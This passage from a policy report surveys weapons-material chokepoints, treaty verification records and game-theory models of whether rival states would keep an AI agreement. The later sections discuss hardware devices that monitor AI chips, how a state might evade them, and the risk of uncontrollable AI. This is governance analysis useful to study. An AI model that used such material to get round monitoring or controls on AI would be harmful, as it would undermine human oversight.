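IFP considers live pathogens about as important a chokepoint as synthetic DNA. In the United States, laboratories that hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins must register with the government, and the FBI vets everyone with access. Many other countries have looser rules or fewer inspectors.

Vetting can fail to identify a dangerous insider. The FBI concluded that a scientist with authorized access to a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Stocktaking, which can track plutonium by weight, is of limited use for microbes because they multiply, so a missing sample may leave no shortage.

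### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Members declare what they make and trade above set amounts, and restrict or ban sales of listed chemicals to countries outside the treaty. Control is difficult because thousands of ordinary factories handle some of the listed chemicals, which also go into pesticides, plastics and ink.

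Export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling listed goods abroad. In 1985, after Iraq had bought ingredients for chemical weapons from Western companies, a number of governments formed the Australia Group to coordinate their lists. The group's members are now 42 countries and the European Union, and its lists also cover pathogens and production equipment. The group isn't based on a treaty, and China and Russia are not members.

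One of its rules deals with leakage. A government that refuses a licence tells the other members, and they agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting it first. A buyer refused by one member therefore can't simply try the next. Developers of AI models have no comparable rule about each other's banned customers.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to control chemical, biological and nuclear materials within its territory and at its borders, but many governments lack the customs officers and laboratories to do it. Rich countries have gaps too. In July 2023, the US Congress failed to renew the law that authorized security inspections at about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites.

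Illegal drugs offer some of the best evidence on what happens when a government cuts off a supply of chemicals. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied a 1995 US operation that closed two suppliers to methamphetamine producers. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent, and related hospital admissions fell by half. But producers found other suppliers. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity and admissions nearly did so within 18. Supplies of weapons materials should recover more slowly, because a new supplier would have no mass market to sell to, though a state with a large budget could still attract one.

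### Radioactive sources

Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, and industry uses them to inspect welds and sterilise equipment. National regulators license the owners. In a voluntary code, the IAEA asks governments to keep a register of the strongest sources and to check that a foreign buyer has permission before approving an export. A country with a weak regulator can accept the code and still lose track of its sources.

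Between 1993 and the end of 2023, governments reported 4,243 incidents to the IAEA in which nuclear or other radioactive material was out of proper control. About 350 of these, or roughly 11 a year, were confirmed or likely cases of trafficking or malicious use. The figures exclude incidents that governments did not notice or chose not to report.

Detectors at many ports and border crossings can find radioactive material. Reducing the need for radioactive sources is a more lasting solution. France and Norway used to treat donated blood with machines containing radioactive caesium, but have replaced them with X-ray machines, which contain no radioactive material to steal.

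### Fissile material

Fissile material has the strictest controls of the four. Only governments and the companies they license can produce it, and inspectors account for civilian stocks under IAEA safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates export controls on nuclear material and equipment. Governments founded it after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes. Its 48 members include China and Russia, neither of which belongs to the Australia Group.

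By NTI's count, more than 50 countries held at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material in 1992, and only 22 do now. Many of the rest gave up highly enriched uranium from research reactors, often with American or Russian help to ship it away. But the world still has more than 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Most of it is in military stocks that no international inspector checks, and the security of those stocks depends on the governments that own them.

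In the worst known failure of these controls, a network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold equipment and other technology for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea from the late 1980s until 2003, with help from businesses in several countries. But all the customers were states, the work took them many years, and Libya never got a working enrichment plant. No terrorist group is known to have come close to making a nuclear weapon.

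### Comparing the chokepoints

A partial regime can achieve more when there are few suppliers, because a handful of governments can cover nearly all of them. It can also achieve more when the material is easy to detect, because authorities may still find it at the border or in storage after someone buys it from an uncontrolled supplier.

| Weapon | Main controlled items | Suppliers or holders | How easy it is to detect | What partial control can achieve |
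|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Made-to-order DNA, live pathogens | About 200 sellers of gene-length DNA; many laboratories with pathogens | Hard, because the quantities are tiny | Little until most sellers screen, then a good deal |
| Chemical | Listed chemicals, production equipment | Thousands of factories | Moderate, because a large attack needs large purchases | Useful against large attacks, weak against small ones |
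| Radiological | Strong radioactive sources | Licensed owners in most countries | Fairly easy with detectors | Moderate; depends on the weakest national regulators |
| Nuclear | Fissile material, enrichment and reprocessing equipment | 22 countries with weapons-usable material | Plants are hard to hide, and owners can account for stocks | A great deal against small groups, less against states |

The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured leakage for any of the four. It is still unwelcome, because controls are weakest on biological weapons, where AI seems most likely to help. Synthetic DNA is the exception that could change this, because it has few suppliers and about 70 per cent of them are in China, the United States and the European Union. If all three made screening compulsory and enforced it, coverage would be near the level where IFP's model shows a large benefit. Without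 China, coverage would be at most about two thirds, even if every other country took part.

### Cost, burden and access

Comparing a sequence with a database is cheap, and free tools exist. Checking customers costs more, because someone has to look into their work and employers. AI could lower that cost, which it rarely does for weapons controls. IFP cites a study in which the check cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, at the same accuracy or better. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders once, AI could cut the cost of the check from 7–20 per cent of the price to less than 2 per cent.

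For Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. These figures imply costs of about £60 million a year. The estimate depends on how likely a synthetic pandemic is and how much screening would reduce that likelihood, and nobody knows either well. If the benefits were a quarter of the estimate, the costs would exceed them.

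Some of the burden falls on people outside the industry. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the US policy to create a huge workload for university biosafety officers, according to 王, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part. Mehta and Hopkins worry that screening rules could protect established companies, because large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. Clear public standards and shared tools would reduce that risk. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins supports screening but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, since they help against natural epidemics as well.

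Researchers in poorer countries have a more serious complaint, which is that sellers judge customers partly by their publications and institutions. This favours a well-known university over a new laboratory in a country that has few laboratories. A rejected order or a month's delay can end a small project. Developing countries have made a similar objection to the Australia Group for decades. They argue that its members promised, in both the chemical and biological weapons conventions, to share technology for peaceful use, yet restrict it through the group. Members reply that they refuse very few licences, which is probably true but leaves out the scientists who never applied. Governments that see export controls as a rich countries' cartel also have less reason to enforce them at their own borders.

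## State weapons programmes, treaties and verification

Export licences, DNA screening and safeguards on AI models all work by denying attackers something they need. They do much less against a government, which can build its own laboratories, make its own DNA, train its own AI models and imprison anyone who talks about the programme. A refused order may delay a state's programme by a few months.

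Most governments don't have biological weapons because they don't want them. The scholar W. Seth Carus reviewed the evidence for the century to 2015 and found about two dozen states that had, or may have had, a biological weapons programme. Many more could have started one. Nathan Paxton, a biological policy specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), points out in the September 2026 essay *Trump-Xi Summit* that the military value of such weapons isn't obvious. They may be cheap and devastating, but they are slow and unpredictable.

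A simple way to write the choice is that a government starts a secret programme if

V > K + p × C

where V is what it expects to gain, K is the cost of the work, p is the chance that others find out and C is the damage if they do. Controls on materials and models raise K, and AI may lower it, but K is small for a rich state either way. Verification, which means checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping it, raises p. Suppose V is 100 and K is 10. If exposure would cost the government 1,000, a 9 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter it. If exposure would cost only 200, the chance has to be 45 per cent. Weak penalties therefore require very good inspectors.

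Real governments are more complicated than this. Along with security, Paxton lists prestige, bureaucratic autonomy, regime survival and even electoral success as possible motives. A weapons institute that wants to keep its budget may care little about sanctions on the rest of the country. V also depends on what a government believes its rivals are doing, and that belief can be wrong.

### How a rival's precautions look like threats

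In a security dilemma, one country does something to protect itself, another sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. Biology is especially prone to this because defence involves much of the same work as attack. Testing a vaccine, for example, means handling the pathogen. In September 2001, American journalists revealed secret US biodefence projects that had copied some steps an attacker might take. The US government said the projects were defensive, and they probably were, but a foreign analyst had no way to confirm it.

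Paxton argues that competition over AI could set off the same process between the United States and China. The argument goes as follows:

1. American politicians and AI executives, from Senator Ted Cruz to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, call for keeping the US lead in AI and locking China out of the gains.
2. Prominent people in the field also say that AI may become powerful enough to end humanity, and put the chance of that at 10 to 25 per cent.
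3. Chinese leaders hear both messages and may conclude that a rival wants sole control of something extremely dangerous, whatever reassurances it gives.
4. Suspicion in one area of a rivalry spreads to others, as the political scientist Robert Jervis showed, so Chinese leaders may also revise their view of what the United States intends with biological weapons.
5. China takes precautions, the United States reads those as preparations for attack, and each side now has more reason to want a weapon.

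A hypothetical example shows how large the fourth step could be. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance that the United States has a secret biological weapons programme at 5 per cent. The United States then denies China its best AI, which they think a country with such a programme would be three times as likely to do as a country without one. The odds that the programme exists rise from 1:19 to 3:19, or about 14 per cent. Two more hostile moves, interpreted the same way, would raise the probability to about 59 per cent.

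That would be bad reasoning, because the United States has commercial and military reasons to deny China advanced AI whether or not it has a biological programme, so the denial is very weak evidence of one. If a country with a programme were only 1.1 times as likely to deny a rival AI as a country without one, the denial should raise the probability from 5 to about 5.5 per cent. The three moves also have a common cause in the rivalry, so counting them separately is a mistake. But Paxton's argument requires only that frightened governments make this kind of mistake, which they do.

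The last step of the argument is weaker. Paxton offers no evidence that AI has changed anyone's mind in Beijing about American biological weapons, and presents this only as a possibility. A biological weapon would also be an odd response to an AI lead, since China has nuclear weapons to deter an attack and could spend the money on its own AI. AI would more plausibly aggravate existing suspicions. Chinese officials have accused the United States of running military biological laboratories abroad. In recent compliance reports, the US State Department judges that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and raises concerns about Chinese research.

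Paxton's worry applies to an American lead without safeguards that China can see and believe in. So safeguards on AI models may have some diplomatic value even where they do little to stop a state's own scientists. (Whether the two countries would keep an agreement on AI itself is a separate problem.)

### The record of three treaties

The Soviet Union was one of three governments entrusted with the Biological Weapons Convention's official documents, but it expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many in an organisation that passed as civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989.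 President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The security dilemma contributed to this. The United States did give up its biological weapons in 1969, but some Soviet officials assumed the announcement was a cover. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has suggested that the United States itself encouraged this mistake by feeding Soviet intelligence false information about its weapons research.

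Even mediocre inspectors could have made a difference. A programme with a 5 per cent chance of exposure each year has a 64 per cent chance of being exposed over 20 years (1 − 0.95²⁰). If AI let a state finish the work in five years, that chance would fall to 23 per cent, even if inspectors were just as good.

OPCW inspectors have overseen the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stock in 2023. No comparable destruction has taken place under the Biological Weapons Convention, and no one knows what stocks existed.

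Two members of the Chemical Weapons Convention still used chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013 after a nerve agent attack near Damascus, and gave up a stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. International investigators established that its forces went on to use chlorine repeatedly and a nerve agent again in 2017. After Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate, the convention's members voted in 2018 to let the OPCW name those responsible for attacks. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, which was a weak penalty. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed all its declared weapons. Less than six months later, its operatives used an undeclared nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. No member has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection of another.

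Nuclear programmes are easier to inspect, because fissile material doesn't multiply and inspectors can weigh it. Even so, Iraq ran a secret programme for years while passing inspections of its declared sites, and its extent became known only after the Gulf War of 1991. That failure led to the Additional Protocol. Inspectors did much better in North Korea in 1992, when their samples contradicted the government's account of its plutonium within months. Other countries then had more than a decade of warning but failed to prevent the first North Korean test in 2006.

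| Treaty | Major known breaches | How others found out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Soviet programme, about 20 years | An outbreak, then defectors | Reciprocal visits, which lapsed in the 1990s |
| Chemical | Syrian stocks and attacks; Russian poisonings | Inspectors, victims and national laboratories | Lost votes for Syria; sanctions by individual governments |
| Nuclear | Secret work in Iraq, North Korea, Libya and elsewhere | War, inspectors and intelligence agencies | Anything from negotiation to bombing; North Korea kept its weapons |

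The table is biased against verified treaties, because inspectors find breaches that would stay secret under a treaty nobody checks. The treaties also cover different weapons. By the 1990s many armies had come to see chemical weapons as a nuisance, so governments gave up something they valued less than nuclear weapons.

Even so, the chemical record suggests that verification can reduce the scale of harm. Syria kept enough to kill hundreds of people, but after handing over 1,300 tonnes, its government could no longer kill as many as before. Removing most of a chemical stockpile removes most of the potential deaths. This isn't true of a contagious disease, since the contents of one hidden freezer could do as much harm as a warehouse full. Biological inspectors would have to detect the programme itself, because reducing its stocks would achieve little.

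### Do treaties change what states do?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them, and almost every other country has joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). This doesn't show that the treaty stopped the spread, because countries that don't want nuclear weapons are the most willing to promise not to build them.

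Comparing treaty members with non-members can badly overstate a treaty's effect. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in a weapon and 20 are tempted. All 80 join the treaty, along with ten of the tempted states. Half of the tempted states in each group then start a programme. The rate is 5 in 90, or about 6 per cent, among members and 5 in 10, or 50 per cent, among non-members. Members appear nine times less likely to seek the weapon, even though the treaty has had no effect.

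Political scientists have argued for years about whether treaties change states' behaviour or mainly attract states that are already willing to comply. Jana von Stein (2005) studied an agreement on currency rules and found that states' reasons for joining explained most of their compliance. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year. They compared members of the same agreement with similar non-members and found that joining had an effect of its own. The answer can therefore depend on how a study accounts for states' prior willingness to comply, even when the treaty is the same.

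For nuclear weapons, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) found that NPT members were less likely to start a programme, but did not find that the treaty had held back proliferation worldwide. They controlled for factors such as a state's rivals, its industry and its alliances with nuclear powers, but not for its private willingness to commit to treaties, which nobody can observe. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to estimate that willingness from each state's record of joining other international treaties, since signing the NPT reveals little about a state that signs nearly every treaty. With that correction, members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

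This is the best statistical evidence that such a treaty restrains anyone, but it isn't conclusive. A government's general willingness to join treaties may be a poor guide to whether it secretly wants a bomb. Only a couple of dozen states have ever seriously explored nuclear weapons, and researchers disagree about when several of them started and stopped, so recoding a few cases can change a result. The NPT also arrived together with American security guarantees and threats, which may explain some of the restraint. Nicholas Miller (2014) found that since the late 1970s the threat of US sanctions has deterred states that depend on the United States, and that most of the states that went ahead anyway had little to lose. That fits the inequality above, in which p matters only when multiplied by C.

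There is no equally good study of the biological convention. A researcher would need to know which states had programmes and when, and without inspections much of that is guesswork. The nuclear findings can't easily be applied to the biological convention, because they come from a treaty with inspectors and powerful enforcers.

Fuhrmann (2009) found that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to begin nuclear weapons programmes later. Other scholars dispute the cause, and a country that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor. But the possibility that assistance encourages weapons programmes also matters for the Biological Weapons Convention, whose poorer members want more help with peaceful science in return for renouncing the weapons. It deserves attention if that help comes to include AI tools for biology.

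### What AI does for inspectors and for cheats

AI could make it much easier to look for signs of a secret weapons programme. Analysts already compare scientific papers, trade records, satellite images and official declarations, and the Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that AI could do this faster and on a larger scale. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to report relevant laboratories and activities every year, but only about half do. Few governments have the staff to read the reports closely. A language model could read all of them, in every language, and compare them with the same institutes' publications.

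Iraq shows that this kind of comparison can work. In the 1990s UN inspectors noticed that the country had imported more biological supplies than its hospitals could have needed. They pressed the point until Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council had given the inspectors the right to go almost anywhere, which no major power would accept today.

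Verification is difficult mainly because dual-use work, by definition, has an innocent explanation. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports a growing belief among some specialists that true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon. But true verification is a rather high standard. Inspectors can be useful without proving innocence, and a moderate chance of catching a cheat may be enough if the penalties are serious.

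AI is also likely to increase the amount of innocent-looking work. If design moves from the bench to the computer, a secret programme needs fewer people and rooms, and leaves less for satellites to detect or defectors to report. Anthropic faced this problem when it reviewed the cases of possible misuse described earlier. Paxton notes that the company had to judge intent from the user's country, the institution's credibility, the maturity of the research and whether someone was hiding their identity. In one case, Claude helped because the work was explicitly about making a pathogen weaker. An inspector using an AI system would face the same ambiguity, and a government that knows what the system checks can make its work appear legitimate.

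False alarms are a further problem because secret programmes are rare. Suppose 10,000 laboratories do relevant work and five of them serve a weapons programme. An AI system flags 90 per cent of the weapons laboratories and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

| Share of guilty laboratories flagged | Share of innocent laboratories flagged | Laboratories flagged | Chance that a flagged laboratory is guilty |
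|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | About 104 | 4% |
| 90% | 0.1% | About 14 | 31% |
| 50% | 1% | About 102 | 2% |

The second row represents a better detector and the third a better disguise. Even the first row would be useful to an organisation with inspectors. About 100 visits a year is manageable, since the OPCW carried out roughly 240 industrial inspections a year before the Covid pandemic. Without inspectors, the same list would give governments that already distrust each other about 100 accusations, nearly all of them false, which could worsen the security dilemma.

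The parties to a treaty would also have to agree on whose AI to use. Russia and China would be unlikely to accept findings from an American model trained on American intelligence, and the United States would be just as unlikely to accept theirs. A shared system would need data and methods that every party could examine, but this access would also help a cheating state avoid detection. AI therefore seems better suited to suggesting what to investigate than to deciding whether a state has broken the treaty.

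### The American proposal of September 2025

Donald Trump took up the idea in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, promising to lead an international effort to enforce the biological convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise, since the United States had ended the last serious attempt at verification in 2001 by rejecting a protocol that had taken years to negotiate. Fluegel notes that Russia called the new proposal "brilliant", and advises supporters of the convention to worry less about the technical details than about keeping the president interested.

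*A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the long-running disarmament blog The Trench, describes how little came of it. Trump had given the subject less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The White House and the State Department published no plan, and the United States submitted no working paper to the meetings in Geneva in December 2025. Instead, it held a lunchtime event on 15 December. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions the event would cover.

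The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control. He listed possible uses of AI, including helping to fill in the annual reports, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains and improving DNA screening. He raised verification in his last paragraph, without mentioning AI. Officials from three other departments talked mostly about drug development and threat modelling. The Trench reports that when someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone could ensure that AI-assisted verification worked, the speakers avoided the question.

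That post comes from an observer who has attended these meetings for 29 years and was sceptical from the start, but the later record supports the scepticism. When the convention's working group met again in August 2026, the only working paper submitted by the opening day was from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The American delegation questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the text on verification. Several of DiNanno's suggestions would still be worth adopting. Better reports and better screening don't need a new treaty, and would also help against non-state attackers.

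### The negotiations in Geneva

The convention's 2022 review conference set up the working group to develop measures, "including possible legally-binding measures", as the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) records. Its seven topics include compliance and verification, scientific developments, and cooperation on peaceful biology. It decides by consensus, so a single delegation can block any decision. It was due to finish in December 2025 but didn't, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports, so it scheduled three more sessions for 2026. Russia then blocked the agenda of the parties' December 2025 annual meeting, which lasted one day.

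The August session went better after a poor start. On the first day, several delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted in private, and the Brazilian chair, Frederico Meyer, sent everyone home early to consider whether they were serious about the talks. Small groups then settled many points in private. By the end of the session, 93.5 per cent of the draft had at least informal agreement, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

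One of the successes was an agreement on the scope of future talks on verification. The draft would set up a further working group for these talks, and delegates had argued over what it could discuss. The Dutch facilitator followed the structure of the convention's first article, so the group would cover prohibited activities, then agents and their quantities, and then equipment and means of delivery. A United Nations transcript of the session shows that no one objected. The wording lets experts discuss almost anything, which is probably why everyone accepted it.

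Agreement was further off than the figure of 93.5 per cent suggests, because delegates had left the hardest subjects until last. They still disagreed about the role of consensus in the new bodies and about the powers of the annual meeting. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies another deep and long-standing dispute over export controls on materials and technology for peaceful work. Iran and Russia had raised the most objections in recent sessions, though the United States was also alone on some points in August. Every agreed paragraph is provisional until all the parties accept the whole report.

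The last session opened on 7 December 2026 with no agreed report and five days to settle the remaining issues. The Brussels Times reported that António Guterres reminded delegates that the convention has no permanent body to assess new science and no dedicated mechanism for cooperation. The draft would create both. The parties' annual meeting, from 14 to 16 December, is due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference. Meyer wants that conference to be able to put the group's recommendations into effect immediately, because the following one isn't due until 2032.

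Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Many governments would then be reluctant to pay for another four years of talks. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, heard some delegates wonder whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie himself suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which could support investigations of attacks but would not cover a secret programme, because it bans only use.

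Countries also disagree about investigations of alleged use. The UN secretary-general can send experts to examine an alleged chemical or biological attack without the Security Council's approval, so no permanent member can veto the inquiry. In October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries asked for a review of this mechanism, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The mechanism's procedures date from the 1980s and could use an update, but a review would also give countries an opportunity to restrict it.

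Even if states reached full agreement in Geneva, they would only create a group to discuss verification. Governance of state biological weapons would remain absent by the four tests during the group's discussions. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to come into force. At that pace, the first biological weapons inspectors would start work in the 2040s.

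## When rival states would keep an agreement on AI

No court can make the United States or China honour an agreement on AI, so each would keep one only while it expected to do better by complying than by cheating. Coordinated governance is therefore possible only if cheating would gain a state little or if the other side would find out quickly. Game theory offers a way to work out how small the gain must be, or how quickly cheating must be detected.

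### A model with two rivals

Aarne and Petrie (2025) present a small model of this choice in an appendix to *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. These are proposed devices that would let one country prove to another what its AI chips have been doing. In the model, two powers have agreed to restrain their development of AI, but either can secretly break the agreement. Once the other side notices, it abandons restraint too, and the two race for a decisive lead.

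Mutual restraint is worth 1 to each side, and everything else is measured against that. Winning the race is worth W. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that ruins both sides, such as a great-power war, an AI system that nobody can control, or catastrophic misuse. A state that cheats gets W only if it wins and there is no catastrophe, so restraint holds if

P(win if one cheats first) × W × (1 − P(catastrophe)) < 1

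In Aarne and Petrie's example, the value of winning, W, is 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. A state that cheated and was certain to win could expect 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 1 / 1.35, or 0.74, which is odds of nearly three to one. If W is 2, the threshold drops to 1 / 1.8, or 0.56.

| Value of winning | Threshold if catastrophe is 10% likely | Threshold if catastrophe is 30% likely |
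|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

A threshold below 0.5 means that two evenly matched rivals would both rather race, and no inspector could change that.

A lot depends on W, which nobody has measured. Aarne and Petrie reason that a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put W somewhere between 2 and 10, while one that is content with its position would put it near 1. They settle on 1.5 as a reasonable balance. Their 10 per cent starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. They raise that figure because an uncontrolled race should be more dangerous than the future in general, and because lesser catastrophes count too. That is sensible, but the model depends on what governments believe, and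 the survey did not cover them.

(The appendix also contains a slip. It gives 1 / W as the chance of catastrophe above which nobody would ever cheat, but the inequality gives 1 − 1 / W. The two agree when W is 2, which makes the mistake easy to miss. When W is 10, the printed rule puts the level at 10 per cent and the right one at 90.)

### What verification changes

Verification lowers the cheat's chance of winning. If the other side noticed a breach at once, both sides would start the race level, and the cheat's chance would be about 0.5. Each month of secret work raises that chance, by an assumed four percentage points in this illustration. An agreement between governments that value winning at 1.5 would then survive if inspectors noticed a breach within six months. If the governments valued winning at 2, inspectors would have about six weeks.

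Aarne and Petrie describe devices that would sit beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof casing, and report on the chip's work. An international body would oversee the factories, keep a register of chips and take some finished devices apart. If it examined one device in every 1,000, it would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one from a batch of 1,000 doctored devices. Countries that trusted nobody else's design could each build their own version of the device's processor, and the chip would lock if the versions gave different results.

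The devices could also block forbidden work, but this may not be safer than only reporting it. With reporting alone, a breach comes to light quickly, though both sides still own huge numbers of unrestricted chips and could start a very fast race the day the agreement collapsed. Blocking would leave both sides with far fewer usable chips for a race, but a state that got around the block would have a better chance of winning because its rivals' chips would still be restricted. Stronger enforcement can therefore make cheating more tempting to any state that thinks it can evade the controls.

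Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power would escape any such system. This hardly matters in a race between great powers, because training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips, but it matters a good deal for terrorism, because running a published model takes far fewer. An agreement on chips could slow the appearance of dangerous new models but do very little about those already in circulation.

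### What the model leaves out

The thresholds in both examples depend heavily on the assumption that losing is as bad as catastrophe. Most governments would rather come second to a dominant rival than suffer a nuclear war. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 0.74 to 0.61 in the first example. In the second, it falls from 0.56 to 0.41, and the agreement collapses even with perfect inspectors. Aarne and Petrie mention this problem and expect it to make cheating "somewhat more tempting in some cases", which seems to understate the effect.

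The two sides may also disagree about the danger. Suppose both value winning at 1.8, but one government puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and the other at 2 per cent. The more worried government would break the agreement only if its chance of winning were above 0.69, while the less worried one would break it at anything above 0.57. If the first to cheat would have a 0.62 chance of winning, only the less worried government breaks the agreement. An agreement therefore lasts only as long as the less worried side is willing to keep it. Governments can also be wrong about their own prospects, and two rivals who each put their own chance of winning at 0.8 would both refuse to sign.

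Sometimes one state really is ahead. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08 from a race, slightly more than it would get from restraint, while the follower expects only 0.27. The follower could then offer concessions, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. A deal worth 1.2 to the leader and 0.8 to the follower would leave both better off than racing, but it is hard to find something the leader wants that the follower can give.

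This analysis leaves out domestic politics. The people who decide whether to cheat may also need to win elections or satisfy companies or ministries, and the next government may not feel bound by the agreement. In 2018 President Trump took the United States out of a nuclear agreement with Iran that his predecessor had made. Suppose each side thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will leave first. Keeping the agreement then risks starting the race from behind, and the threshold in the first example falls from 0.74 to about 0.63, although neither side has become greedier.

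Scholars disagree about whether rival states face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other does too, and races only out of fear. Aarne and Petrie's model is a trust dilemma whenever their inequality holds. In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) finds the prisoner's dilemma plausible for advanced AI, because a developer that races gains a decisive lead if its rivals hold back, and one that holds back falls behind if they race. Dasdan does not try to prove this, and cites others who call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. Reassurance can be enough to solve a trust dilemma, but a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties, or rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time.

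### Races with more rivals

In Aarne and Petrie's model, two powers choose whether to race. In an older paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman assume that everyone is racing and ask how careful the winner will be. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins as long as there is no disaster, to 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

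If everyone knows everyone's skill, only the two best teams matter. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety, but won't go below (1 − e) × s, because at that point it would rather let the leader win. To stay in front, the leader needs a lead of at least s − (1 − e) × s, which is e × s. The safest it can afford to be is therefore

safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity cuts that to 40 per cent. With a lead of only 0.1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

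More rivals raise the chance of disaster because they shorten the leader's average lead. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. For bitter rivals, the average chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 per cent. These percentages depend on how the model is scaled, so they aren't forecasts. Adding rivals has less effect when skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

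Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's skill. This is compatible with the case for verification, which rests on states knowing whether their rivals are keeping the agreement. A state that knows its rival is complying has a reason to comply too, whereas learning that the rival is close behind gives it a reason to cut corners. Inspectors can't always confirm compliance without revealing capability, since anyone who checks a data centre also learns how big it is. A device that confirmed compliance and revealed nothing else would therefore be valuable.

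Dasdan points out that the model includes competing teams but no governments. Its "safety" also means keeping the AI itself from causing a disaster. The same logic should apply to safeguards against weapons misuse to the extent that they delay a release or lose customers. Anthropic's former provision for relaxing safeguards once a competitor had done without them fits that logic well. But filtering questions about viruses probably takes a developer much less time than making sure that a very powerful system is under control, so developers should feel less pressure to skimp on it.

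### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Rivals who can't agree might still restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a counterpart to nuclear deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks at first and, in extreme cases, with strikes on data centres. They think the leading powers are already in this position because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

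In the two-player model, sabotage, like verification, lowers a cheat's chance of winning. If a cheat would otherwise have an 80 per cent chance of winning, and its rival has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project, the cheat's chance falls to 32 per cent. That is below the threshold at which cheating is worthwhile, even when winning is worth 2.

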